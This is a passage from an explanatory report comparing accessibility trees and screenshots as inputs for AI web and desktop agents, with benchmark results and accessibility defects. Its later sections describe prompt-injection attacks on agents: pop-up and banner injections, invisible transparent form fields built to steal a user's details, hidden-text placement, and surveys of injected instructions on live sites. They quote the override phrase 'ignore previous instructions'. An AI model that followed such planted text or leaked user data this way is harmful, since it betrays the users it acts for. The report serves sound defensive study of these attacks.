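| Pop-up | 90.4% / 0% | 73.4% / 0.8% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Similar task | 66.4% / 5.3% | 44.7% / 33.6% | 0.9% / 47.4% |

The filter stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent still failed almost every task with a pop-up. The pop-up's close button contained the attack text, so the filter removed the button along with the rest. The pop-up stayed open, and the agent couldn't see what was blocking its clicks. The warning alone stopped every pop-up attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let it complete 20% of the tasks, compared with 2% when it also had the filter.

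The few successful banner attacks happened mostly on nearly empty pages, such as a "not found" error, where the filter had little else to keep. An attacker who knows how the system works could also write text aimed at the filter, since the small model has to read the whole tree. The low attack rates in the table may not hold against such an attacker.

### One platform and older models

Enomoto and colleagues say they don't know whether their result applies to other websites. Their follow-up gives some reason to expect that an agent may lose less by using the tree on ordinary websites. In its 42 cases from WebLinx, a set of recorded steps on real websites, an element's text was among the essential details 60% of the time, compared with 31% on WorkArena, and ids weren't among the five most important attributes. The most important attribute was a link's address, which Playwright already includes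 in its snapshots.

*Web$hell* (2026) warns that detailed browser views can use up a model's input limit when an agent collects information from many pages. At the average HTML length in the WorkArena tests, 40 product pages would take about 2.3 million tokens. Plain text would be much shorter, but it can leave out the buttons and fields that an agent needs to act.

Newer models have replaced the strongest ones the NEC team tested. If they handle long inputs better, full HTML should cause them fewer errors. But they may not improve by the same 17.5 points, because a model that completes nearly every task from the tree has little room to improve. Smaller and cheaper models may still have the same trouble as gpt-oss-20b, so developers who use them have good reason to start with the tree.

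The tests also did not cover a compromise in which the agent works from the tree and looks up the HTML of a single element when its label is unclear. An agent can do this with Playwright's script tool. This approach might provide much of the benefit of full HTML with far fewer tokens, provided the model can detect when the tree is missing something.

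## OSWorld and the agents that work from screenshots alone

Every agent in the WorkArena tests received some text version of the page. Many of the strongest computer-use agents now choose each click from a screenshot alone, an approach that usually gave the worst results in 2024. The change is easiest to follow on OSWorld, where agents operate a whole desktop instead of a single website.

### Tree against screenshot in 2024

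*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks in ordinary Linux programs, such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Each task starts on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in a prepared state. In one task, a presentation is open and the agent has to duplicate the last two slides. When the agent stops, a script checks the machine's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. Computer science students who were new to the software completed 72.36% of the tasks.

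The agents had 15 steps per task. Their accessibility tree came from the operating system and covered the whole desktop. Unfiltered, it could run to millions of tokens, so the researchers removed some elements and kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the rest. Unlike Playwright's snapshots, this tree had no identifiers that the agent could use to click an element, so the agent clicked at screen coordinates, which it worked out from the positions in the tree. In another setting, the agent received a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements and could choose a number instead.

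| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (GPT-4V for images) | 12.2% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 2.4% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

On OSWorld, no model scored above 5.8% from screenshots alone. Giving the two OpenAI models the accessibility tree instead more than doubled their scores, and adding a screenshot to the tree did not raise them further. Xie and colleagues found that models struggled to work out precise coordinates from screenshots, whereas the tree supplied them. The researchers still expected screenshots alone to be the best choice in the long run, because some software has a poor tree and a large tree takes a lot of processing.

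In the meantime, developers filled gaps in the accessibility tree with information from the screen. *Agent S* (2024) used the tree together with a screenshot, and added text recognized on the screen to the tree.

### From 5% to 86%

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes later fixes to about 300 problems in the benchmark, including websites that had changed and scripts that rejected correct answers. The table shows scores on the corrected version from models that received screenshots but no accessibility tree. GPT-5.4's score comes from OpenAI. The others are from runs that allowed 100 steps per task, and come from *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results published by the agent company Yutori.

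| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | July 2025 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% with a human score of 72.4%. The human score dates from 2024, when students attempted the uncorrected tasks in software they didn't know. Someone who uses a spreadsheet every day would probably score higher, though the later Claude models also score well above 72.4%.

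Almost no agents on the OSWorld leaderboard still use the accessibility tree. Among results above 35%, only AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small specialised model, used it. It scored 47.3% in August 2025, and a version from the following month scored 48.0% without the tree. The top agent, which scored 90.2%, didn't use the tree either, but it could write code.

### Why these scores cannot rank the views

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web from screenshots alone, and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified with both the DOM and screenshots. The two benchmarks have different websites, tasks and graders, any of which could explain the gap, so these results don't show that access to the DOM made the agent worse.

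People also find some benchmarks harder than others. In a test by Xie and colleagues, they completed 88% of 100 tasks from the original WebArena, compared with 72% on OSWorld. GPT-5.4 did better on the revised OSWorld than on the revised WebArena. To measure what DOM access contributes, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it.

Scores on a single benchmark can be hard to compare too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% on OSWorld-Verified with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100, so part of the progress since 2024 comes from letting agents work for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed every OSWorld task and found that about 15% need only a terminal, where the user types commands. In another 30%, scripts can replace much of the clicking. Epoch saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for a spreadsheet task even though it had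 no code tool. A high score without the accessibility tree therefore doesn't prove that the agent read the screen well. Epoch also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

Agent rankings can change when users choose the tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set their own tasks and compared two anonymous agents. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code, had led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 with 60.76%, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. On users' tasks, CoAct-1 was correct 41.8% of the time and Claude 52.0%, although CoAct-1 had only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often picked the wrong tool or used it badly.

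### The same tasks with and without a tree

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) made a much fairer comparison. It tested each model in the same harness on 2,910 short tasks built around common parts of web pages, such as date pickers and filterable tables. In one setting, the model received a screenshot and clicked at coordinates. In another, it also received the accessibility tree and named its targets by identifier.

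| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.5% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 89.6% |

Newer models have become much better at finding things on a screen, which was the main problem the accessibility tree solved in 2024. From screenshots, GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher than GPT-5 mini, but with the tree it scored four points lower.

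A strong model can still benefit from the tree. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score from screenshots and gained four points when given the tree. GPT-5.4 lost two, but the tree setting also required it to refer to elements by identifier, which is awkward when the task is to drag a slider to a particular point. GPT-5.4 fell further, to 77.0%, with numbered boxes on the screenshot, which also required identifiers but didn't include the tree's text. The extra text may therefore not have caused the drop.

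Some smaller models still perform like those of 2024. Takeshita and colleagues, whose compressed tree appeared in the previous section, also tested Qwen3-VL-32B on OSWorld from screenshots alone, and it completed 7.0% of tasks, compared with 15.6% using the ordinary accessibility tree. The harness may partly explain the low screenshot score, since a related model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, scored 41.6% from screenshots on Yutori's list with 100 steps instead of 15.

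### Scores on OSWorld 2.0

Developers now report results on OSWorld 2.0, a separate and much harder benchmark. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent's partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes, while its strict score counts only tasks in which it passes every checkpoint.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work offline and lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, with a strict score of 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. It isn't clear from these figures which model is better. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among its improvements.

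These scores are also weaker evidence of what models can do from screenshots alone than the scores on OSWorld-Verified, where Fable 5 and Opus 5 had neither the accessibility tree nor a code tool, according to the leaderboard. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as using screenshots "and other tool results", which can include content from the DOM when the model's scripts use Playwright. Scripts that use PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys, still depend on finding the right coordinates. Astra's 72.6% is good evidence that it can operate a computer, but it doesn't show how well the model would do with only screenshots.

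### Accessibility trees outside the browser

Desktop and phone operating systems offer accessibility interfaces so that screen readers can work in every application. Windows has UI Automation, macOS has its Accessibility API, and Android lets apps register as accessibility services. A program that uses one of these interfaces can read each element's role, name and state, much as in a browser, and can also press buttons and fill in text fields.

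How much the tree contains depends on the application. Standard buttons and text fields usually come with descriptions, but developers who draw their own controls have to add them, and many games have none. Some desktop applications use Chromium, the engine behind Chrome, which may build its tree only after it detects a program that needs one. An agent can therefore get an almost empty tree even when the window looks normal.

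Some accessibility trees are very large. In tests by Takeshita and colleagues, the tree averaged 30,181 tokens for tasks in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, compared with 820 for basic operating-system tasks. Large trees also take longer to capture because the agent's program has to request the elements from another program, often in many separate calls.

A screenshot takes about the same time however many elements are on the screen. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measured 0.26 to 0.35 seconds to capture one in the Gym-Anything test harness, plus about 0.2 seconds to transfer it. The harness also spent 2.1 seconds on fixed waits after every action. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), the main delays came from calls to the model for planning, reflection and judging. Capture time probably matters only when the accessibility tree is very large or the rest of the agent is very fast.

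### What one permission allows

Accessibility interfaces have no equivalent of the same-origin policy between applications, since a screen reader has to work in all of them. On macOS, the user grants a program the Accessibility permission once, in the privacy settings. The program can then read text and press buttons in almost any open application, including email and banking. Password fields normally hide what the user types, but private messages and bank balances have no such protection by default. Windows doesn't ask for permission, so an ordinary program can read and operate other programs' windows, except those running with administrator rights.

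On macOS, an agent needs one permission to record the screen and another, called Accessibility, to click in other applications. A screenshot agent that can click may therefore also be allowed to read the accessibility tree, even if its developer never uses the tree.

Criminals have exploited accessibility services on Android for years. A banking trojan poses as a useful app and persuades the user to turn on its accessibility service. Cerberus used this access to steal one-time login codes from Google Authenticator, and SharkBot used it to fill in money transfers inside the victim's own banking app. Neither trojan needed a language model to do this. A legitimate agent with the same permission could do similar damage if a prompt injection took control of it, whether the agent read the attacker's text from an accessibility tree or a screenshot.

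Google has responded with restrictions that also affect agents. Since Android 13, a user who installs an app from a downloaded file has to go through an extra step to allow restricted settings before turning on the app's accessibility service. Since Android 14, developers can mark parts of their apps as sensitive, which hides them from any accessibility service that isn't declared as a tool for disabled people. A shopping agent whose purpose is declared truthfully would not receive those parts in its accessibility tree.

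On a desktop, running the agent in a virtual machine is a simpler way to limit its access. The permission then covers only the applications inside the virtual machine, so the agent can't read the user's email unless someone has set up the account there. OpenAI's guide also tells developers to have users confirm purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, because a website can read a field before the form is submitted.

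### What pixels and trees miss

The tree's advantage with off-screen content is less reliable outside the browser, because many desktop and phone applications create only the list rows currently in view. Xie and colleagues also filtered their tree by visibility, so their 2024 comparison probably reflects little of this advantage.

Screenshots and accessibility trees can both fail to show exact values. A spreadsheet cell can show 0.33 when the file contains 0.3333, and a narrow column can cut off a long name. The tree may contain only the displayed text, in which case the agent has to click the cell or read the file with a script.

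Screenshot agents have difficulty with small targets, but higher image resolution helps considerably. OpenAI first reported 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified for GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% with a setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate elements in a screenshot, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the models Guan and colleagues tested, the accessibility tree's advantage over screenshots grew as pages became more cluttered and tightly spaced. Across all the agents, average scores were below 60% on tasks with sliders, splitters and drag-and-drop lists, although people finish those tasks in one or two steps.

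The accessibility tree is least useful when a task depends on how something looks. It can list a chart's title without the heights of its bars, and Takeshita and colleagues note that it leaves out the shapes and colours of icons. In one OSWorld task, the user wants the background layer of an image filled with green and the object left unchanged. An agent with only the tree might find the right menu in GIMP, but it couldn't see whether the green had covered the object.

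## Misleading labels and incomplete trees on ordinary websites

An accessibility tree can contain wrong information without anyone trying to deceive the agent. A developer might copy a button and forget to change its ARIA label, or build a menu that works with a mouse but has no role in the tree. Sighted visitors don't notice, but an agent may press the wrong button.

### Cancel instead of Save

*How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes 100 tests that the web consultancy Merj built for agents, followed by trials on live websites. Merj ran several models repeatedly and recorded each step. In one test, Merj put misleading ARIA labels on two buttons and told agents to save a document. One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 of its runs.

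The simplest version of such a page swaps the labels:

```html
<button aria-label="Cancel">Save</button>
<button aria-label="Save">Cancel</button>
```

An `aria-label` replaces the visible text as the button's name, so the snapshot would be:

```
- button "Cancel" [ref=e5]
- button "Save" [ref=e6]
```

An agent with only this snapshot would click e6, which is the button that people see as "Cancel".

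An agent guessing between two buttons would almost never pick the same one all 25 times. But the figure covers only the first click, by one agent on one test. An agent that noticed the document was still unsaved could try the other button, provided "Cancel" hadn't already discarded the work. Zecchini also warns that the results apply to particular model versions. Merj began the research in November 2025. Some tests that agents failed that December may now be easy for them, and new models may fail in new ways.

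Invisible labels can also change what agents click. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) added ARIA roles, text alternatives and off-screen text to advertising content that agents had ignored, and the agents then began clicking it.

Such mistakes can last a long time on real websites. A person who can't save a document may complain to the site's owner, but an agent usually tells only its user that it couldn't finish. The agent's visit also looks much like a person's in the site's statistics.

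### How each defect misleads an agent

Suppose the kettle shop's delivery page had this snapshot:

```
- dialog [ref=e2]:
  - button [ref=e3]
  - button [ref=e4]
- textbox "Country" [ref=e6]
- textbox "Postcode" [ref=e8]
- checkbox "Add gift wrap, £4.00" [ref=e10]
- generic [ref=e12]: Use my saved address
- button "Place order" [ref=e14]
- paragraph [ref=e20]: Leave out the space
```

The dialog appears on screen as a cookie notice with a tick and a cross. Neither icon has a name, so the agent has to guess which button refuses the cookies. In a similar example from *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a screen reader announces a consent banner only as "dialog". Vardanyan found that even well-known form builders had unlabelled buttons for opening date pickers and dropdown menus.

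Missing names are common in phone apps too. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens that researchers use to train agents. In the newer collection, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and for input controls the share was 73%. These figures are upper limits on the share of elements with missing names, because an element without a description may still get a name from a nearby label or its own text.

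A name can also be too vague, as when twenty different links are all named "read more". Sighted people can tell these links apart by the text around them, but *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) points out that the browser's rules for calculating names can miss that context. An agent with the whole snapshot may still find the context in the neighbouring lines, but a filter that keeps only the links would remove it.

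The "Country" field is a dropdown menu, but its developer has given it the role of a text box. The agent may type "France" into it and move on while the menu stays on its first entry.

The "Use my saved address" button works when clicked, but its developer built it from a `div` without a role. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* warns that an agent reading the DOM may not realise that such an element does anything. An agent that missed the button would probably type out the whole address or report that it couldn't find the saved one.

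Suppose a gift-wrap box is ticked on the screen, but the page's script hasn't updated its state in the accessibility tree. An agent reading the tree will think the box is unticked. If the customer doesn't want gift wrap, the agent leaves the box alone and the customer pays £4 extra. If the customer does want it, the agent clicks the box, which removes the gift wrap from the order.

Screen-reader users can also miss a message that appears without being announced, such as "Postcode not recognised". Agents have an advantage because the message will be in their next snapshot. But if the site only turns the field's border red, the snapshot stays the same, and the agent may keep clicking "Place order" without finding out what is wrong.

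The last line, "Leave out the space", is a hint for the postcode field. Vardanyan found that many sites put such hints at the end of the page's code, to avoid problems with overlapping layers, and don't link them to their fields. The hint appears beside the field on the screen but far from it in the snapshot. The same problem can separate a product's name from its price, so an agent comparing kettles could match one with the wrong price.

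### How common the defects are

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, checks the home pages of the top million websites every year with its automated tool, WAVE. Its *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that WebAIM found at least one failure to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard, on 95.9% of the pages. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) gives 94.8% for 2025 and 97.8% for 2019.

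Pages have also grown. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* puts the average at 1,437 elements, 22.5% more than a year earlier. Errors rose by 10.1%, so errors per element fell by about a tenth. For an agent that needs one particular button, this rate may matter more than the total number of errors.

Many of the errors don't affect the accessibility tree at all. The most common is low-contrast text, which WebAIM found on 83.9% of pages. But automated tools miss many errors that do affect agents. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which WAVE covered only 13 of 86 WCAG criteria. It also reports a test of 11 rule-based checkers on cases that often required interacting with the page, such as moving through a form by keyboard. The best combination of rules from all 11 found only 33.5% of the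 errors, though the researchers had deliberately included many unusual cases.

ARIA is supposed to fix missing roles and names, but Orosa notes in *94.8% of Home Pages Fail WCAG* that pages with more ARIA tend to have more errors in WebAIM's 2025 results. One reason is that complex pages have more custom controls, which need more ARIA and create more opportunities for mistakes of every kind. ARIA can also introduce errors itself, since browsers don't check that it is correct. The correlation can't show how much each reason contributes.

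Some misuse of ARIA doesn't appear in the error counts. In *Uncanny A11y*, Roselli (2019) criticises developers who use `aria-label` to add a hint, and notes that automated checkers don't flag this. If the kettle shop gave its "Buy now" button the label "Opens the delivery page", the hint would replace the button's name, and a customer's agent looking for "Buy now" in the snapshot wouldn't find it.

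### Websites written by coding agents

According to Wanscher and colleagues, WebAIM suspects that AI-assisted coding contributed to the rise in errors. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents produce when nobody asks for accessibility. They had Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode build 90 websites (course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals) with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Playwright scripts then worked through each site's main tasks while three automated checkers examined the pages.

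Of the 90 websites, 80 passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. On average, 80 elements per site had at least one error.

| Problem | Websites affected, out of 90 | Affects the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 90 | No |
| Missing or wrong name, role or state | 58 | Yes |
| Structure or relationships missing from the code | 37 | Yes |
| Accessible name doesn't match the visible label | 36 | Yes |
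| Part of the page can't be used by keyboard | 22 | Not necessarily |
| Image or chart without a text alternative | 21 | Yes |

The fourth row counts the kind of mismatch Merj created on purpose. In one example, a button had the visible text "EpochHistory, in context" and the accessible name "Go to course catalog". That name describes what the button does, so it might help an agent. Swapped "Save" and "Cancel" labels are much more dangerous, but the count doesn't distinguish between these kinds of mismatch.

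The coding agents mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable summaries of the model's reasoning, but no run included an accessibility test. The researchers then rebuilt 24 of the websites using a Skill (a file of instructions that the agent can load) for auditing accessibility. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the score for whether the site worked fell by 19 points, so developers need to rerun the ordinary tests after accessibility repairs.

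Other tests also suggest that instructions help but aren't enough. In the latest test from Intopia's benchmark of AI coding models, updated in December 2026, every model improved with an accessibility Skill, though the benchmark covers only simple components. *Prompt and Circumstance* (Gustafson, 2026) describes a study of 26,100 AI-generated form components in which no prompt reliably made the code accessible.

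### Whether accessible sites are better for agents

AI companies and consultancies often tell website owners that accessibility helps agents. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site. It’s Breaking* quotes OpenAI's advice that its ChatGPT Atlas browser uses ARIA to interpret pages. Zecchini argues that many agent failures come from defects that accessibility specialists already fix. The mechanisms above make this plausible, but there is less direct evidence than the advice suggests.

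*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compared an ordinary website with an "agent-ready" version, using three models and five tasks. The paper's percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per task on each version.

| Task | Ordinary version | Agent-ready version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

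The gains on the first three tasks are too large to be due to chance, but the gains on the last two could be. A website's design can therefore make a large difference to how well agents perform. But the redesign aimed to make the site easier to read, act on and make decisions from, which is broader than accessibility, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would come from correct names, roles and states alone.

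*A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) restricted the agent instead of changing the software. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B had to work by keyboard while a screen reader ran, although they could still see the whole desktop. This tests how well agents work under the conditions that disabled people face, so it doesn't show whether agents do better on accessible websites.

A higher accessibility score doesn't necessarily mean a better tree. Huq and colleagues found that a Skill that dealt only with contrast raised the average score to 92.6, slightly higher than their general Skill did. Changing the colour of text doesn't change the accessibility tree, so an agent working from snapshots of the tree would gain nothing from that part of the improvement. A website owner who wants to help agents would do better to start with the names and states of the controls people need for the main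 tasks, and then test those tasks with an agent.

Work done for agents could also make websites worse for disabled people. If a shop added instructions for agents to its labels, screen-reader users would have to listen to them. Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026) reports that W3C warned in an October discussion paper against bending ARIA to suit agents. In *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, Flanagan (2026) thinks it is too early to know whether commercial interest in agents will help or harm accessibility.

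### When the tree and the screen disagree

The usual remedy for an unreliable tree is to give the agent a screenshot as well. web.dev describes modern agents as taking a list of controls from the DOM and accessibility tree, then comparing it with the rendered page. Vardanyan's agent, which adds screenshots to its snapshots when needed, completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% reported for earlier agents and 95.7% for people. Vardanyan also improved the agent's tools and instructions, so the higher score can't be attributed to screenshots alone.

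Having both views only helps if the agent notices when they differ. With the swapped labels, the model would have to work out that e6 in the snapshot is the button marked "Cancel" in the picture. An ordinary snapshot doesn't give e6's position, though Playwright's `boxes` option does. Models may miss such problems even when looking for them. When Zhong and colleagues had general-purpose web agents look for accessibility errors on real pages, the best agent found only 36.0% of the errors experts had identified.

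The harness could make the comparison more reliably. Before clicking a button, it could compare the accessible name with the visible text and warn the model if they don't match. This wouldn't need another model call. But the harness couldn't simply refuse to click whenever they differ, because harmless mismatches like the course catalogue's are common.

When the views of a page disagree, which one the agent should trust depends on what they disagree about. For a button's label, the screen is usually the better guide on an honest website, because the owner and most visitors see it and would notice a mistake. (The next section covers deliberately deceptive labels.) For an ordinary HTML checkbox, a script can read from the DOM the value that the browser will use when it submits the form. A custom checkbox may keep its real state in the page's own code, so the agent may have to click it and see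 what changes, such as the total price.

An agent can reasonably try an action it can undo. Before placing an order or discarding a document, it should resolve the disagreement, and ask the user if it can't.

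## Invisible form fields and hidden text

Most of the defects in the previous section were accidents, but an attacker can mislead an agent in the same way on purpose, for instance by adding a form field that is in the page's code but can't be seen on the screen. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would type private details into such fields. The title stands for "environmental injection attack", because the attacker changes the page the agent works on.

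### A second field for the same name

Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the website's code. This could happen if one of the site's developers is dishonest or unknowingly uses a code library that someone has tampered with. The attacker doesn't know what any user will ask for, but can see which details the site's forms collect. The attack also must not disrupt the user's task, because a customer whose order fails may notice that something is wrong.

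On the kettle shop's delivery page, the attacker would add another text box just above "Full name" and set its opacity to zero, which makes it completely transparent. The box still takes up space, but a person looking at the page sees only a slightly wider gap, and a careful attacker can remove even that. The box stays in the HTML and the accessibility tree, with a label claiming that the customer's name belongs there:

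```
- textbox "(the attacker's instruction)" [ref=e3]
- textbox "Full name" [ref=e4]
```

An attacker who wants an agent to fill in a hidden form field is better off making the field transparent than using `display: none`, which removes it from the accessibility tree. The agent can also type into a transparent field, since harnesses such as Playwright treat it as visible.

A script on the page watches the extra box. One second after the agent stops typing, the script sends the text to the attacker's server and deletes the box. The agent doesn't have to press a button, and its next view of the page looks normal. In the tests, agents that had leaked a detail nearly always chose a correct next action, but the researchers didn't follow each task to the end. On the delivery page, for example, the real "Full name" field might still be empty, and the agent would have to fill it in before the shop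 accepted the order.

### Single details and whole requests

The researchers took 177 steps from Mind2Web in which the agent had to enter a personal detail, such as an email address. They used saved copies of real websites and made-up personal details. Their agent, SeeAct, worked in two stages. First, a model described the next action in words from a screenshot, such as typing the customer's name into the name field. Then it used the screenshot and the page's HTML to pick the element.

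| Model | Correct steps without an attack | Single detail stolen (best attack) | Whole request stolen (best attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 70% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 72B | 55% | 49% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 10% | 16% | 0% |

For single details, the researchers tried 24 combinations of design and position on each model. The most successful was a copy of the real field, with an instruction in its ARIA label, placed just above the original, which fooled GPT-4V 70% of the time. The same copy fooled it only 4% of the time at the bottom of the page, and 38% on average over all eight positions. Since an attacker can choose the position, 70% is probably a better guide than the average to what a careful attacker could have achieved.

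A whole request can reveal much more than a name. A request to book a flight, for example, might include the user's route, travel date and email address. An invisible field never captured the whole request, because SeeAct's first stage used only the screenshot, which looked normal. The model read the attacker's label only after choosing to type a name, so the label could only change where the name went. When the researchers raised the opacity to 0.2, the text became faintly visible in the screenshot, and GPT-4V typed the whole request in up to 16% of steps. However, an attentive user could have seen the text too.

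The 70% figure for theft of single details is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker who can run scripts on a shop's page can already copy whatever a customer types into the real fields, with or without an agent. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and say the new danger is theft of the whole request, which the user gives to the agent and never types into the page. An attacker could also use an invisible field to request something the shop doesn't need, such as a date of birth, but the tests covered only details that the task required.

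Ordinary defences did little to stop the attack. VirusTotal, a malware scanner, flagged none of the altered pages, and each of three warnings tried in the agent's instructions barely changed the attack's success rates. A harness could drop every transparent element, but many sites use transparency for things that fade into view, so the agent might lose a menu or a button it needs.

All three models are now obsolete, so the percentages are no guide to current agents. The method still applies to any agent whose view of the page includes transparent fields.

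### Where hidden text ends up

Hidden text without a form field may be enough for an attacker who only wants to influence an agent. Whether the text reaches the agent depends on how the attacker hides it and which view of the page the harness provides.

| Where the text is | Raw HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element with `display: none` | Yes | No, unless another element uses it as a name | No |
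| Transparent element | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text in the same colour as the background | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text moved far outside the window | Yes | Yes | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | No | No |
| Metadata in a `meta` tag | Yes | No | No |
| Alternative text of an image | Yes | Yes, as the image's name | Only if the image fails to load |
| ARIA label | Yes | Yes, as the element's name | No |
| Words painted into a picture | No | No | Yes |

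Raw HTML exposes an agent to the most kinds of hidden text. The accessibility tree excludes comments and metadata because they contain nothing for a screen reader to present, but it includes ARIA labels and alternative text, which are meant for screen readers. Individual harnesses can add or remove text. A later section covers which browser agents read hidden elements.

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), Verma tested eight places where instructions can be hidden in a web page. Verma built 140 pages, each in a clean version and a version with one hidden instruction, and had two models summarize them from the HTML and from the visible text. Most of the instructions were harmless, such as one to write like a pirate. They changed Llama 4 Scout's summaries of 41 pages (29.3%) and Gemma 9B's summaries of 22 pages (15.7%).

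Instructions in metadata, comments or scripts accounted for 44 of the 63 successes, none of which would have reached an agent reading the accessibility tree. Transparent text accounted for the other 19. Verma lists no successes for ARIA labels, alternative text or `display: none`. ARIA labels can still work, though, since the best attack on GPT-4V used one. If Verma's random assignment was roughly even, each method appeared on only 17 or 18 pages. A model also has less reason to read a button's label when writing a summary than when filling in a form.

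### Hidden instructions on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. The pages came from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They checked the matches and confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Data from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

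| Where the instruction was | Number | In the accessibility tree? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | No |
| Page elements | 4,608 | Usually |
| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 | No |
| Comments | 675 | No |
| Metadata | 221 | Only the 8 in page titles |

A server sends HTTP headers along with a page, but the browser doesn't display them. About 70% of the instructions were in headers or other places that neither the accessibility tree nor a screenshot includes. Those instructions could affect a program that downloads pages for a language model, but an agent working from snapshots would never receive them.

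In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements. About a third of those instructions had disappeared. They classed 2,703 of the remaining instructions as hidden and 236 as visible. They counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background fell below the usual accessibility minimum. Much legible grey text also falls below that minimum, so the hidden share may be too high.

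More than half of the instructions were meant to disrupt the AI system, for example by making it output random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,100 to expose bots. Another 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. In the Common Crawl pages, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions, while comments and other user posts contained only 220. An instruction in Dana's kettle review would therefore be unusual, although Common Crawl misses most social media and pages behind a login.

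The search relied on nearly 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". It would probably have missed the labels that Liao and colleagues used, which read like normal guidance on a form. It would also miss text optimized against a particular model, a technique the next section covers (Johnson, Pham and Le, *The Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). The count is therefore a minimum and overrepresents crude attacks.

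Google also searched Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One page sent AI systems to another page that never finished loading. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts.

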